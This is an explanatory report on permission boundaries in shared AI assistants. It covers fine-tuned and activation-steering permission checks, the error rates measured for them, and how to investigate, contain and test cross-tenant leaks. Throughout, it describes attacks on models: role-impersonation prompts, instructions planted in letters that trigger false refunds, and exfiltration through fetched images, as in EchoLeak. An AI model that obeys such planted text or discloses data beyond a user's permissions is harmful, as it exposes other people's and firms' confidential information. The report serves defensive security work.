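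Klisura and colleagues made their answer key with ordinary code, which compared the tables and columns that a question needed with those the role could read. A database can make the same comparison whenever a query arrives, without the model errors shown in the table, so the case for using a model here at all is weaker. The researchers wanted to find out whether models can reason about permissions, and they recommend combining such reasoning with structured enforcement.

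### Deciding before answering

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, object that filters and prompt rules are separate from the reasoning that produces an answer. They fine-tuned models to write out a permission decision first. The system prompt lists the user's permission labels, and every retrieved document and tool has labels too. The model states which labels the request requires, which ones the user has and whether they match. Only then does it answer or refuse:

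Pr(decision, answer | input) = Pr(decision | input) × Pr(answer | input, decision)

This equation holds for any model that writes one part of its output before another, so the protection depends on whether training has taught the model to decide correctly and act on its decision.

Li and colleagues tested three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, which covered knowledge from training, supplied documents and actions on a phone. The models refused nearly all unauthorized requests. Their accuracy on permitted requests ranged from 1.5 percentage points above that of ordinarily fine-tuned models to 10.3 points below it.

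The researchers then tried eight kinds of attack on questions about biological, chemical and computer security. Users with the wrong label succeeded at most 0.27% of the time. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 6.54% of questions from visitors with no label, who should have been the easiest to refuse, even without an attack. Under seven of the eight attacks, it answered 4.49–9.12% of their questions. The two larger models answered at most 0.27% of these visitors' questions.

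Inserting a false mismatch into the model's written decision raised refusals of permitted requests from 0% to 100%, so the model seems to act on what it has written. An attacker who got the model to write a false match might therefore be able to make it disclose what it should withhold.

### Steering the model's activations

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the same question produced distinguishable activations in the middle layers under different permissions. Their method, AAAC, leaves the model unchanged and averages the activations from a small set of examples to get an "anchor" for each permission.

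When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for her permission. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software adjusts the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*c*ₚ − *h*) − *β* Σⱼ(*c*ⱼ − *h*)

Here *h* is the original set of activations, *c*ₚ is the anchor for the user's permission, and each *c*ⱼ is the anchor for a permission she lacks. The *α* term pulls the activations toward her own anchor, and the *β* term pushes them away from the others.

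Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a synthetic set of 11,000 questions about five company departments. AAAC's violation score was 0.5–0.9%, compared with 1.8–3.3% when the prompt contained the rules. This score measures how often restricted terms appear in the answers, not the share of requests that leaked. Attacks such as impersonating another role succeeded 8.4–10.1% of the time against AAAC, compared with 27.8–31.0% against rules in the prompt.

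PERMIT, by some of the same researchers, trains its adjustments instead of using averages. It learns a small set of directions in which permissions change the model's activations (32 out of 4,096 in LLaMA 3.1 8B), and it learns a correction within those directions for each permission level. In an example about a medical record, a user at the lowest level learns only that the visit concerned health. The next level adds the patient's age, sex and symptoms, and higher levels add the name and then the contact details. Similar levels could let Ana learn that the driver was ill without learning the diagnosis.

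With LLaMA 3.1 8B, PERMIT leaked restricted information in 0.0% of tests, against 9.0% for rules in the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 2.5% and 42.2%. Under attack prompts, such as ones telling LLaMA to pretend the user was an administrator, PERMIT leaked in 1.0% of tests, against 14.0% for the prompt rules. PERMIT's answers were almost as good as those of an unprotected LLaMA, with an F1 score of 0.828 against 0.853.

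These leakage rates are probably too low, because Sun and colleagues counted a leak only when the answer contained matching text from a restricted field. They could have missed an answer that paraphrased the diagnosis. They also used only about 300 test questions per permission level, so even if they had found no leaks at one level, the true rate could still be nearly 1%.

### Why a low error rate may not be enough

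Bhattarai and Vu argue that training can't produce a firm security boundary, because an attacker can imitate any wording or marker the model has learned to trust. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness if it reads the same text. They write that "probabilistic compliance is not compliance", but they don't claim that every system will be broken into.

In the talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler, a director at the security company NCC Group, recommends trusting a model only as much as the least trusted input it receives. Developers can test a design by imagining an attacker in the model's place. If Birch's contract is in the prompt, the attacker already has it, even if the model has learned to refuse requests for it. Brauchler also advises keeping the authorization mechanism out of the prompt entirely, whereas Chain-of-Authorization puts the user's permissions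 in the prompt.

Even a small error rate can also cause many disclosures when there are many requests. If an assistant receives 10,000 forbidden requests a day and wrongly answers 1% of them, it makes 100 disclosures a day. The verifier's 5.3% rate on BIRD would mean 530, and even the 0.14% that Chain-of-Authorization achieved in several tests would mean 14.

An attacker can also keep trying. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one disclosure (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50). At AAAC's success rates under attack, seven or eight attempts would give the same chance. Repeated attempts don't help against a tenant filter like the one that stopped all 90 injection probes in Arceo and Narsing's test.

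More capable models won't necessarily leak less. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen models in retrieval systems and found that those better at following instructions tended to have a higher risk of leaking.

Deterministic checks can also give the wrong result, as with the overshared pay file. Bhatt and colleagues, who argue strongly for deterministic enforcement, acknowledge that access lists can contain errors that somebody has to find and correct. But correcting the list fixes the problem for every later request, whereas a model that answers one forbidden question in a hundred has no equivalent entry to correct.

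### What the experiments tested

Klisura and colleagues tested no attacks. The attacks on Chain-of-Authorization, AAAC and PERMIT were prompts from a user who wanted forbidden information, so they are a poor guide to what happens when Ana asks an innocent question and a customer's letter contains the malicious instruction. AAAC was also tested only on single questions, but in Khaderi and colleagues' experiment, keeping the full conversation history multiplied disclosures by 3.6 to 4.9 when retrieval was on.

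All four experiments kept their policies fixed, though some changes should be easy. Chain-of-Authorization reads the user's labels from the prompt, so the software could remove one of Ana's labels before her next question. A new category of confidential information would be harder to add, because the model would probably need more training to recognize it. AAAC would need a new anchor, and PERMIT would need a new correction. The closest thing to a test of new policies is the move from Spider to BIRD, where the fine-tuned models did much worse.

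Lorenzo and colleagues avoid retraining by describing each role to the model in ordinary language. Their best model handled 85% of the test questions correctly. With the same model writing the answers, a conventional filter that matched role names achieved 91%.

Rates of wrongful refusal are also hard to compare across studies. The table above gives the share of refusals that were wrong, not the share of permitted requests that the model refused. The other three studies mainly measured the quality of permitted answers. AAAC's answers met the user's authorized need 75.2–83.9% of the time. The lowest figure was for Gemma-7B, compared with 81.2% when the rules were in the prompt, so steering seems to have led to fewer useful answers.

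The strongest argument for a check inside the model is that it might prevent forbidden inferences, but these four experiments provide almost no evidence on whether it does. Zhang and colleagues say AAAC may struggle with cases such as combining information across permissions. Patil and colleagues did test inference, and with their best compromise the model still answered 10–14% of the sensitive questions.

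### Using a model-level check behind an outside check

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Sun and colleagues describe PERMIT as a way to strengthen existing access control, not replace it. A vendor can combine the two by letting the model withhold information but never grant access:

disclose = outside check permits **and** model-level check permits

This arrangement suits the delivery report. Ana is allowed to read the report, so the outside check lets it through, and the model tries to leave out the driver's diagnosis. If the diagnosis is in a separate field, the software should remove that field before assembling the prompt. The model-level check is more useful for free text, where no field marks the sensitive part.

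A model-level check could also catch some failures of the outside check. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 forbidden requests get past the outside check each day, and the model wrongly answers 1% of those. That leaves 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 disclosures a day, or one every five days. But this assumes the two checks fail independently. Chain-of-Authorization reads document labels, so a pay file with the wrong label could cause both checks to fail. A model that has learned to recognize salaries might still withhold them.

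The benefit is smaller for simple inferences. The model could refuse to calculate the average salary in a one-person department, but Ana can divide the wage bill by the headcount herself. Alder would do better to hide the wage bills of very small departments from her, which ordinary code can do by checking the headcount. A model-level check makes more sense when the inference depends on more documents than anyone would have time to compare by hand.

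For knowledge from training, Bhatt and colleagues propose an outside check on who may use the model. A user may use a fine-tuned model only if she is allowed to read every document in its fine-tuning data:

access(*u*, *M*) = permit only if *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit for every *d* ∈ *D*ₘ

Here *M* is the model and *D*ₘ is the set of confidential documents used to fine-tune it. If Alder fine-tuned a model on the pay file, only the HR officers could use it. A model trained on all of Alder's files might be available to nobody. Everyone could use a model trained only on the staff handbook, but it would contain less company information. Bhatt and colleagues look for a compromise by treating each existing access list as a possible group of users and finding the documents the whole group may read. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on company data.

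This rule makes revocation difficult. If an HR officer loses access to one of the model's training documents, she should also lose access to the model until someone retrains it without that document. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing permissions to future work. A vendor that keeps confidential documents out of training and supplies them only through retrieval avoids this problem.

A model-level check shouldn't replace the tenant filter or the limits on tool calls. Ana never needs Birch's contract, so there is no reason to put it in her prompt and rely on the model to keep it secret. Ordinary code can compare a $600 refund with her $100 limit and get the answer right every time.

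## How can investigators tell which boundary failed?

Suppose Ana reports that the assistant has quoted contract terms she doesn't recognize. The investigator first has to find out whether the terms are real. If the model made them up, no permission check failed, and a tighter filter wouldn't prevent the problem.

### A leak or an invention

Screenshots in a September 2026 complaint about Instinct, a personal AI assistant, could not show whether the assistant had leaked real information or made it up, because a screenshot doesn't show where an answer's contents came from. The assistant's own explanation proved nothing either. When a user asks a model about its sources, the model generates another answer from whatever is in its prompt. Unless the software has put the retrieval records there, the model can only guess, so it may report a breach that never happened or deny a real one.

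The distinction also affects which guidance applies. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, proposes separate categories for security incidents, which include breaches of confidentiality, and malfunctions, which include hallucinations. NIST plans a separate line of work on each. A leak caused by a forgotten filter fits the security category awkwardly. The category's definition covers any unlawful threat to confidentiality, but its heading is "AI Under Attack", and this kind of leak involves no attack.

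Retrieval records are the best evidence. If they show that the software put Birch's contract in Ana's prompt, data crossed the boundary, even if the model barely used the contract.

Without those records, the investigator can look for an exact match between the answer and a stored document. How much a match proves depends on how easily the model could have guessed the same words:

odds of a leak after a match = odds before × Pr(match | leak) ÷ Pr(match | invention)

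Suppose a model inventing a penalty for late delivery would choose 2% a week one time in five. If an answer gives that figure and Birch's contract does too, the match multiplies the odds of a leak by at most five. If the answer also contains Birch's randomly assigned eight-digit contract number, that match multiplies the odds by up to 100 million.

The vendor has to make this comparison, because Alder's administrator has no right to open Birch's contract. The vendor can tell Alder whether the text matched without showing it the contract.

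Matching leaked details to a real person shows that the data is real, but not how it reached the model's output. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi reportedly gave one user another person's resume during a routine task. According to the OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026), an AI-written summary, the name, phone number and work history were authentic. The model is therefore very unlikely to have invented the resume. But the resume could have come from another user's upload, a public web page or training data, and only the first would be a failure of the boundary between users.

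Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because the model may have paraphrased the document or somebody may have deleted it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that an organization that observes only inputs and outputs will struggle to tell contaminated retrieval data from a faulty outside service or a hallucination. An investigator with only those records should report the cause as unknown. Concluding that the model made the information up requires a complete record of the prompt.

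### Six questions

Investigators should first save the original answer, the request's identifier and the relevant logs. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, notes that a model generally won't produce the same output twice from the same input. Rerunning the search with the same filter on a saved copy of the index is more informative than asking the assistant again. New questions can also add entries to the assistant's cache and memory, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

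The investigator can then work through these questions:

1. Does the text exist in any store? The search should cover source files, the index, caches, memory and tool results, including old versions. If the text exists only on public pages or in Ana's own files, the assistant has not shown her anything forbidden.
2. Which tenant owns it? The answer should come from the storage account that holds the original file, because the tag in the index may itself be wrong. If Birch owns the text, the tenant boundary failed, and the remaining questions are about where.
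3. Could this user open it directly in the source system at that time? If she couldn't, the index probably lacked the file's access list or had an old copy. If she could, the cause may be oversharing, a separate rule about what the assistant may process, or an answer that other people could also read.
4. Did the search carry the right user and tenant filter? A missing filter is a fault in the application. A filter with the wrong name in it suggests that the application misidentified the user. If the filter was right and the search still returned a forbidden chunk, the chunk had a wrong label or the database ignored the filter.
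5. Did the text come from the index, a cache, memory or a tool? If the search returned nothing forbidden, the text reached the prompt or the answer by another route, and that route needed its own check.
6. Under whose credential did each tool run, and where did its output go? A call that exceeded Ana's rights is a failure at the model-to-tool boundary. So is a call within her rights that sent data to a destination she didn't choose, as in EchoLeak.

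The words "at that time" in the third question matter because permissions may change before the investigator checks them. If the HR director corrects the pay file's access list after Ana's complaint and then tests it, the server will deny Ana access. The index will then appear to be at fault, although the file was open to all staff when she asked. The investigator needs the file's permission history, and whoever corrects the access list should first save a copy of the old one.

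An August 2026 case shows why the fifth question matters. According to the AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page, the assistant Instinct summarized the product founder Claire Vo's emails three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account. Vo said that the connector was off, but Instinct had kept copies for later searches. Reporting indicates that the newest stored email predated the disconnection, whereas a later one would have pointed to a credential that still worked. The problem therefore appears to have been the retained copies, and revoking the credential again would not have helped.

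The table gives common symptoms, the evidence that would confirm a cause, and the label.

| Symptom | Confirming evidence | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sees a colleague's salary | The server refused her at the time; the index had no access list or an old one | User-to-data |
| Ana sees a colleague's salary | The server would have opened the file for her | None in the assistant; the source permissions were too broad |
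| A whole channel sees a salary | The software checked only the person who asked | User-to-data |
| The assistant summarizes a labeled file for someone who may read it | A rule barred the assistant from processing that label | User-to-data; the assistant lacked permission |
| Ana sees Birch's terms | The search had no tenant filter or the wrong one | Tenant-to-tenant, at the search |
| Ana sees Birch's terms | The answer came from a cache entry created for Birch | Tenant-to-tenant, at the cache |
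| Ana gets an answer to a question she never asked | The response carries another session's request identifier | Tenant-to-tenant, or user-to-data inside one firm |
| A refund exceeds Ana's limit | The tool ran under the service account | Model-to-tool |
| Data reaches an outside address | Every read was permitted, but an outgoing request carried the data | Model-to-tool, at the destination |
| Ana sees plausible terms that match nothing | The complete prompt record contains no source for them | None; probably an invention |

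### Naming the failure

Several checks often fail in one incident, and different teams will describe it by the part they look after. To keep labels consistent, investigators should label each incident by the earliest check that should have blocked the request. The incident record should then list the later checks that also failed.

"Earliest" means earliest along the data's path, not first found by investigators. In the earlier example where the model opens Birch's contract through a file-opening tool, the check on the tool call comes before the tenant check. Investigators therefore classify the incident as a model-to-tool failure and record that the tenant check also failed.

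The label doesn't measure harm. In that example, Birch's contract reached another firm, so the vendor has to tell Birch, no matter what it calls the incident.

Investigators may find it useful to record how each later check failed. The check may never have run, may have run for the wrong user or tenant, or may have run correctly on a false record. The first two failures call for changing the software, and the third calls for correcting the record and searching for others with the same error. A check that rightly allowed something, such as the one that gave Ana access to a letter with a planted instruction, doesn't belong on the list of failures.

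The main alternative is to classify incidents by component. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), from the security nonprofit OWASP, groups its diagnostic criteria by layer of the AI system. A company can then see which team to call, but the leak may appear in a component that is working properly.

### An incident at Alder

On Tuesday morning Ana asks, "What does our contract say about late deliveries?" The assistant replies that under clause 14.3 the supplier owes 2% of the order's value for each week of delay, up to 10%. Alder's supply contract has only twelve clauses, so Ana complains.

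Alder's administrator reasonably suspects that the model invented the clause, because models do make up clause numbers. The vendor's investigator searches both firms' files and finds clause 14.3, with both percentages, in Birch's contract. The clause appears in no public source. The investigator then collects the log entries for the steps that led to Ana's answer.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Sunday 02:10:44 | index job 77: source = birch-storage/supply-contract; chunk = 913-6; tenant tag = alder |
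| Monday 16:40:03 | request 417: user = omar; tenant = alder; cache = miss |
| Monday 16:40:04 | search 417: filter = tenant alder; policy = v31; chunks = 207-3, 913-6 |
| Monday 16:40:07 | cache write: answer = 88; tenant = alder; origin = request 417; chunks = 207-3, 913-6 |
| Tuesday 10:02:11 | request 501: user = ana; tenant = alder; cache = hit, answer 88 |
| Tuesday 10:02:12 | response 501: recipient = ana's session; tool calls = none |

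Ana's request alone is not enough evidence to blame the cache. The cache answered her question without querying the index, and the answer contained Birch's terms. Caches that ignore tenants are a known fault, so an investigator who starts with her request could easily stop there. The vendor could clear the cache and add a tenant condition within an hour, but that might not fix the underlying failure.

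But answer 88 already belongs to Alder. Omar, who also works there, asked the question that produced it, so the cache passed an answer from one Alder employee to another. If the vendor cleared the cache, Ana's next question would go to the index and retrieve chunk 913-6 again.

The investigator traces answer 88 back to Omar's search, which had a filter for the correct firm, Alder. The filter let through chunk 913-6, which came from Birch's storage, because index job 77 had mistakenly tagged it as Alder's on Sunday.

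If the contract carries Alder's tag, Birch's own staff should have been unable to find it since Sunday. There would be no reason to expect this if the cache were at fault. The vendor's support desk did receive a complaint on Monday from Birch's buyer that the assistant had "forgotten" the contract.

The boundary between tenants failed at indexing, where the system should have compared the tag with the storage owner and rejected the write. The search filter and the cache ran correctly, but both failed later because they relied on a false record. The model-to-tool boundary wasn't involved because there were no tool calls.

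Chunk identifiers also let the investigator trace in the other direction, from a chunk's source to its recipients. The investigator can search the logs for every chunk that job 77 took from Birch's storage and list everyone who received one, including Omar, who never complained.

### Records to keep

The investigator could follow the contract back to Sunday only because each component had recorded the right details. For every request, the system should keep:

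- the user, as established by the login session
- the tenant, from the same source
- the version of the access policy in force
- the filter that the index received
- the identifiers and versions of the retrieved chunks
- cache hits, with the request that created each cached answer
- the arguments of each tool call
- the subject of the token, meaning the person or program in whose name the tool ran
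- the destination of every output, including web addresses that the software fetched

One request identifier should connect all of these. Memory entries need the same treatment as cached answers. Index jobs should record each chunk's source and tag.

The component that enforces a rule should record what it did. If the application logs a filter before sending it, the log will show a correct filter even when a bug drops it on the way to the database. Tool calls have the same problem. A log that contains only the model's proposed refund can't show whether any money moved, so the investigator would also need the payment company's record. AI Engineer's *AI security* recommends evidence that distinguishes a proposal, a denial, an accepted request and a completed effect.

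Published guidance covers only part of this list. The Coalition for Secure AI includes user or machine identity, retrieved documents, tool calls and session identifiers among the attributes to log, along with the full prompt and answer. It doesn't name the tenant, the search filter or the policy version. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, comes closer to covering the six questions. It recommends recording which documents the assistant retrieved, whether the system allowed or blocked access, and each tool call's parameters and target system. It also recommends logging changes to permissions and policies, which would help investigators reconstruct what Ana could open on a given day. But its list omits tenants, cache hits and the subject of a token.

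With either list alone, the vendor could have established that Ana received Birch's terms, but it might well have ended its investigation at the cache. The omissions are understandable because neither document is specifically about systems that several organizations share. The coalition's framework also covers poisoned training data and stolen models, and the Isle of Man page covers systems built on language models in general.

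More specific official guidance may not come soon. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November 2, lists updating NIST's general incident-response guidelines and work on evidence collection among future areas. In the opinion piece *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises on data incidents, writes that few organizations have updated their response plans for AI.

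### When the audit log is incomplete

A customer usually depends on the vendor's audit log, and an empty log can mean that nothing happened or that the software failed to record what happened.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a fault of the second kind in 2025. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without recording in the audit log that it had opened the file. Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring, noticed this on July 4 while testing a product that relied on the log. A user could cause the gap deliberately, but it also happened by chance. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem to Microsoft about a year earlier.

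Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for August 17, 2025. It assigned no public vulnerability number and told Pistachio that it did not plan to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reported that Microsoft had informed neither the affected customers nor the public.

The flaw could mislead an investigation, although it didn't let anyone read a forbidden file. Suppose the HR director wants to know whether an employee used Copilot to read a file in June 2025. A record of access is still good evidence that the employee did, but a missing record no longer shows that they didn't. Investigators may need other evidence, such as the conversation itself, though Pistachio found that Copilot's chat history could also be incomplete.

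When Copilot opens a file for a user, the log contains a Copilot interaction instead of the usual file-access entry. An investigator who searches only for file-access entries will miss every normal Copilot read, even if the log is complete.

Records of who changed the system can also have gaps. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of administrative change in Microsoft's tool for building assistants left no log entry in late August and September 2025, although Microsoft's documentation described them as logged. The changes were to an assistant's login requirement, its conversation logging, the people it was shared with, and its published version. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an assistant to anonymous visitors, switched off its conversation log and published the result without any of these changes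 being logged. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, demonstrated the gap but didn't report that anyone had exploited it.

Microsoft fixed all four by early October. In November, Datadog found that two of them were again missing from the log, and in March 2026 it still saw them only some of the time. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

A company can test its log before an incident to learn how far to trust it. An administrator can open a known file through the assistant, change a harmless setting, and check that both entries appear after 24 hours, the time Datadog allowed for late entries. The regression Datadog found shows why it helps to repeat the test regularly, since a vendor can break a working log without telling anyone.

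### Logs can leak too

The Coalition for Secure AI wants the system to preserve prompts and raw outputs, which makes sense for an investigation. But prompt logs, like the traces described earlier, contain confidential passages without their access lists.

Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), an October report about the AI service 302.ai, describes how Cybernews found exposed storage that held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody confirmed any malicious access.

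AWS advises giving as few people as possible access to such logs and masking sensitive data in them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping either a redacted prompt or a hash of it, along with the time, user and model. A hash is a short value computed from text, and the same text always produces the same hash.

Both methods have drawbacks. Investigators can't use a masked contract number to confirm a match. A hash can confirm that a prompt contained an exact text, but one changed comma produces a different hash. Hashing also protects short, predictable text poorly, because someone who stole the hash of a salary could hash every plausible salary and see which one matched. A hash that depends on a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

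Logging chunk identifiers instead of the passages still seems the best compromise for retrieved text. The vendor should also log version numbers and keep old versions for as long as it keeps the logs, under the same access rules as the originals, so that investigators can see what the model received. In tool calls, the amount and the destination are often the evidence, so the software can store those in full and hash free text, such as the note on a receipt.

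Because the logs are long, companies may also want a model to read them. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target such analysis tools. The letter that caused a false refund is in the log with its instruction intact, so a model investigating the refund will read the instruction too. That model shouldn't have any tool that can send data out or change the evidence.

### First containment

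The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping continuing harm first, with reversible measures, while the Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment, including the state of the embedding database. A vendor can mostly reconcile the two by switching off access without deleting anything, making the copies, and only then cleaning up. The coalition's suggestions for assistants with memory include resetting the memory and purging conversation history, but doing that before making copies could erase the only record of how the data got out.

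For a user-to-data failure, the vendor can usually remove the affected file or folder from search and leave the assistant running. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends isolating the smallest affected part, because a company that can't locate a problematic file or table may have to shut down the whole system. If the source permissions were too broad, somebody must also save a copy of them and then correct them.

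A failure between tenants calls for a broader response at first. Until the vendor knows why Birch's contract reached Ana, it can't know which other firms have the same problem. It should suspend the shared route, which might be the index, the cache or a connector, until the cause is clear. In the example, that would mean stopping shared search for perhaps a few hours, then hiding job 77's chunks and any cached answers or memory notes based on them. Suspending only the cache would leave the index serving the same text.

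At the model-to-tool boundary, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends disabling tools or making them read-only, requiring approval for high-impact actions, and replacing the credentials the tools used. Read-only access stops false refunds, but it may not stop data from leaving. In EchoLeak, fetching an image, which is a read operation, was enough to carry data out. When the problem is an unauthorized destination, the vendor has to block outgoing requests, including those made by the software that displays the answer. If a planted instruction caused the call, the document containing it should also be removed from retrieval.

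### Testing the repair

A repaired system may still leak even if it no longer gives Ana the wrong answer. The model might phrase its reply differently, or somebody may have cleared the cached answer. A better test, which extends the one suggested earlier for connectors, uses two test tenants with separate logins and a marker document planted in each.

Each marker document should contain a fact found nowhere else, such as a penalty of 3.7% a week under a contract with an invented supplier. A made-up fact works better than a random string alone, because the model may repeat the fact in its own words but leave out the string. The documents should cover the same topic, so that a question from one tenant would retrieve the other tenant's document if the filter failed.

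Investigators need three results before they can rely on the test. Each tenant must be able to find its own marker, or the test may pass only because search is broken. The other tenant's marker must be absent from the retrieved chunks, the prompt and the answer. The same test must also fail on a copy of the system from before the repair, because otherwise it hasn't tested the fault.

The tester should try every route that could carry the text. To test the cache, one tenant asks a question and the other repeats it word for word. To test memory, one tenant mentions its marker in conversation and the other asks about it later. Previews, connectors, shared traces and tools each need a separate test. The essential test for the fault at Alder is to run the indexing job on both tenants' storage and compare each chunk's tag with its source.

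Ordinary software tests often miss these faults. AI in Testing Daily's *Dual-Tenant Verification and 404 Anti-Enumeration Oracles in AI-Generated APIs* (2026) explains that AI coding assistants tend to write tests in which a single user creates a record and reads it back. The user owns the record, so the test passes whether or not the code checks ownership. The article recommends using one tenant's credential to try to read, change and delete another tenant's records. Each attempt should get the same response as a request for a record that doesn't exist.

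The tester should then check the database, because software can change a record and still return an error. The article cites a flaw in Meteroid, where the code for changing a coupon's status looked up the coupon by identifier without checking which tenant owned it. A logged-in user could therefore change another tenant's coupon and read its details. To test the refund tool the same way, the tester can request $600 as a test user with a $100 limit, then check the payment records rather than rely on the assistant's statement that it refused.

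The same method works inside a firm, with two test users and a marker file that only one of them may open. The tester should also withdraw that user's permission and measure how long the assistant keeps showing the file.

If a filter only compares labels, testing every route matters more than repeating the same question. Faults that depend on timing take many repetitions to detect, with both tenants sending requests at the same moment. If a server mixes up two customers' requests once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The vendor can keep the two test tenants and rerun all the tests whenever it changes the index, the cache or a tool.
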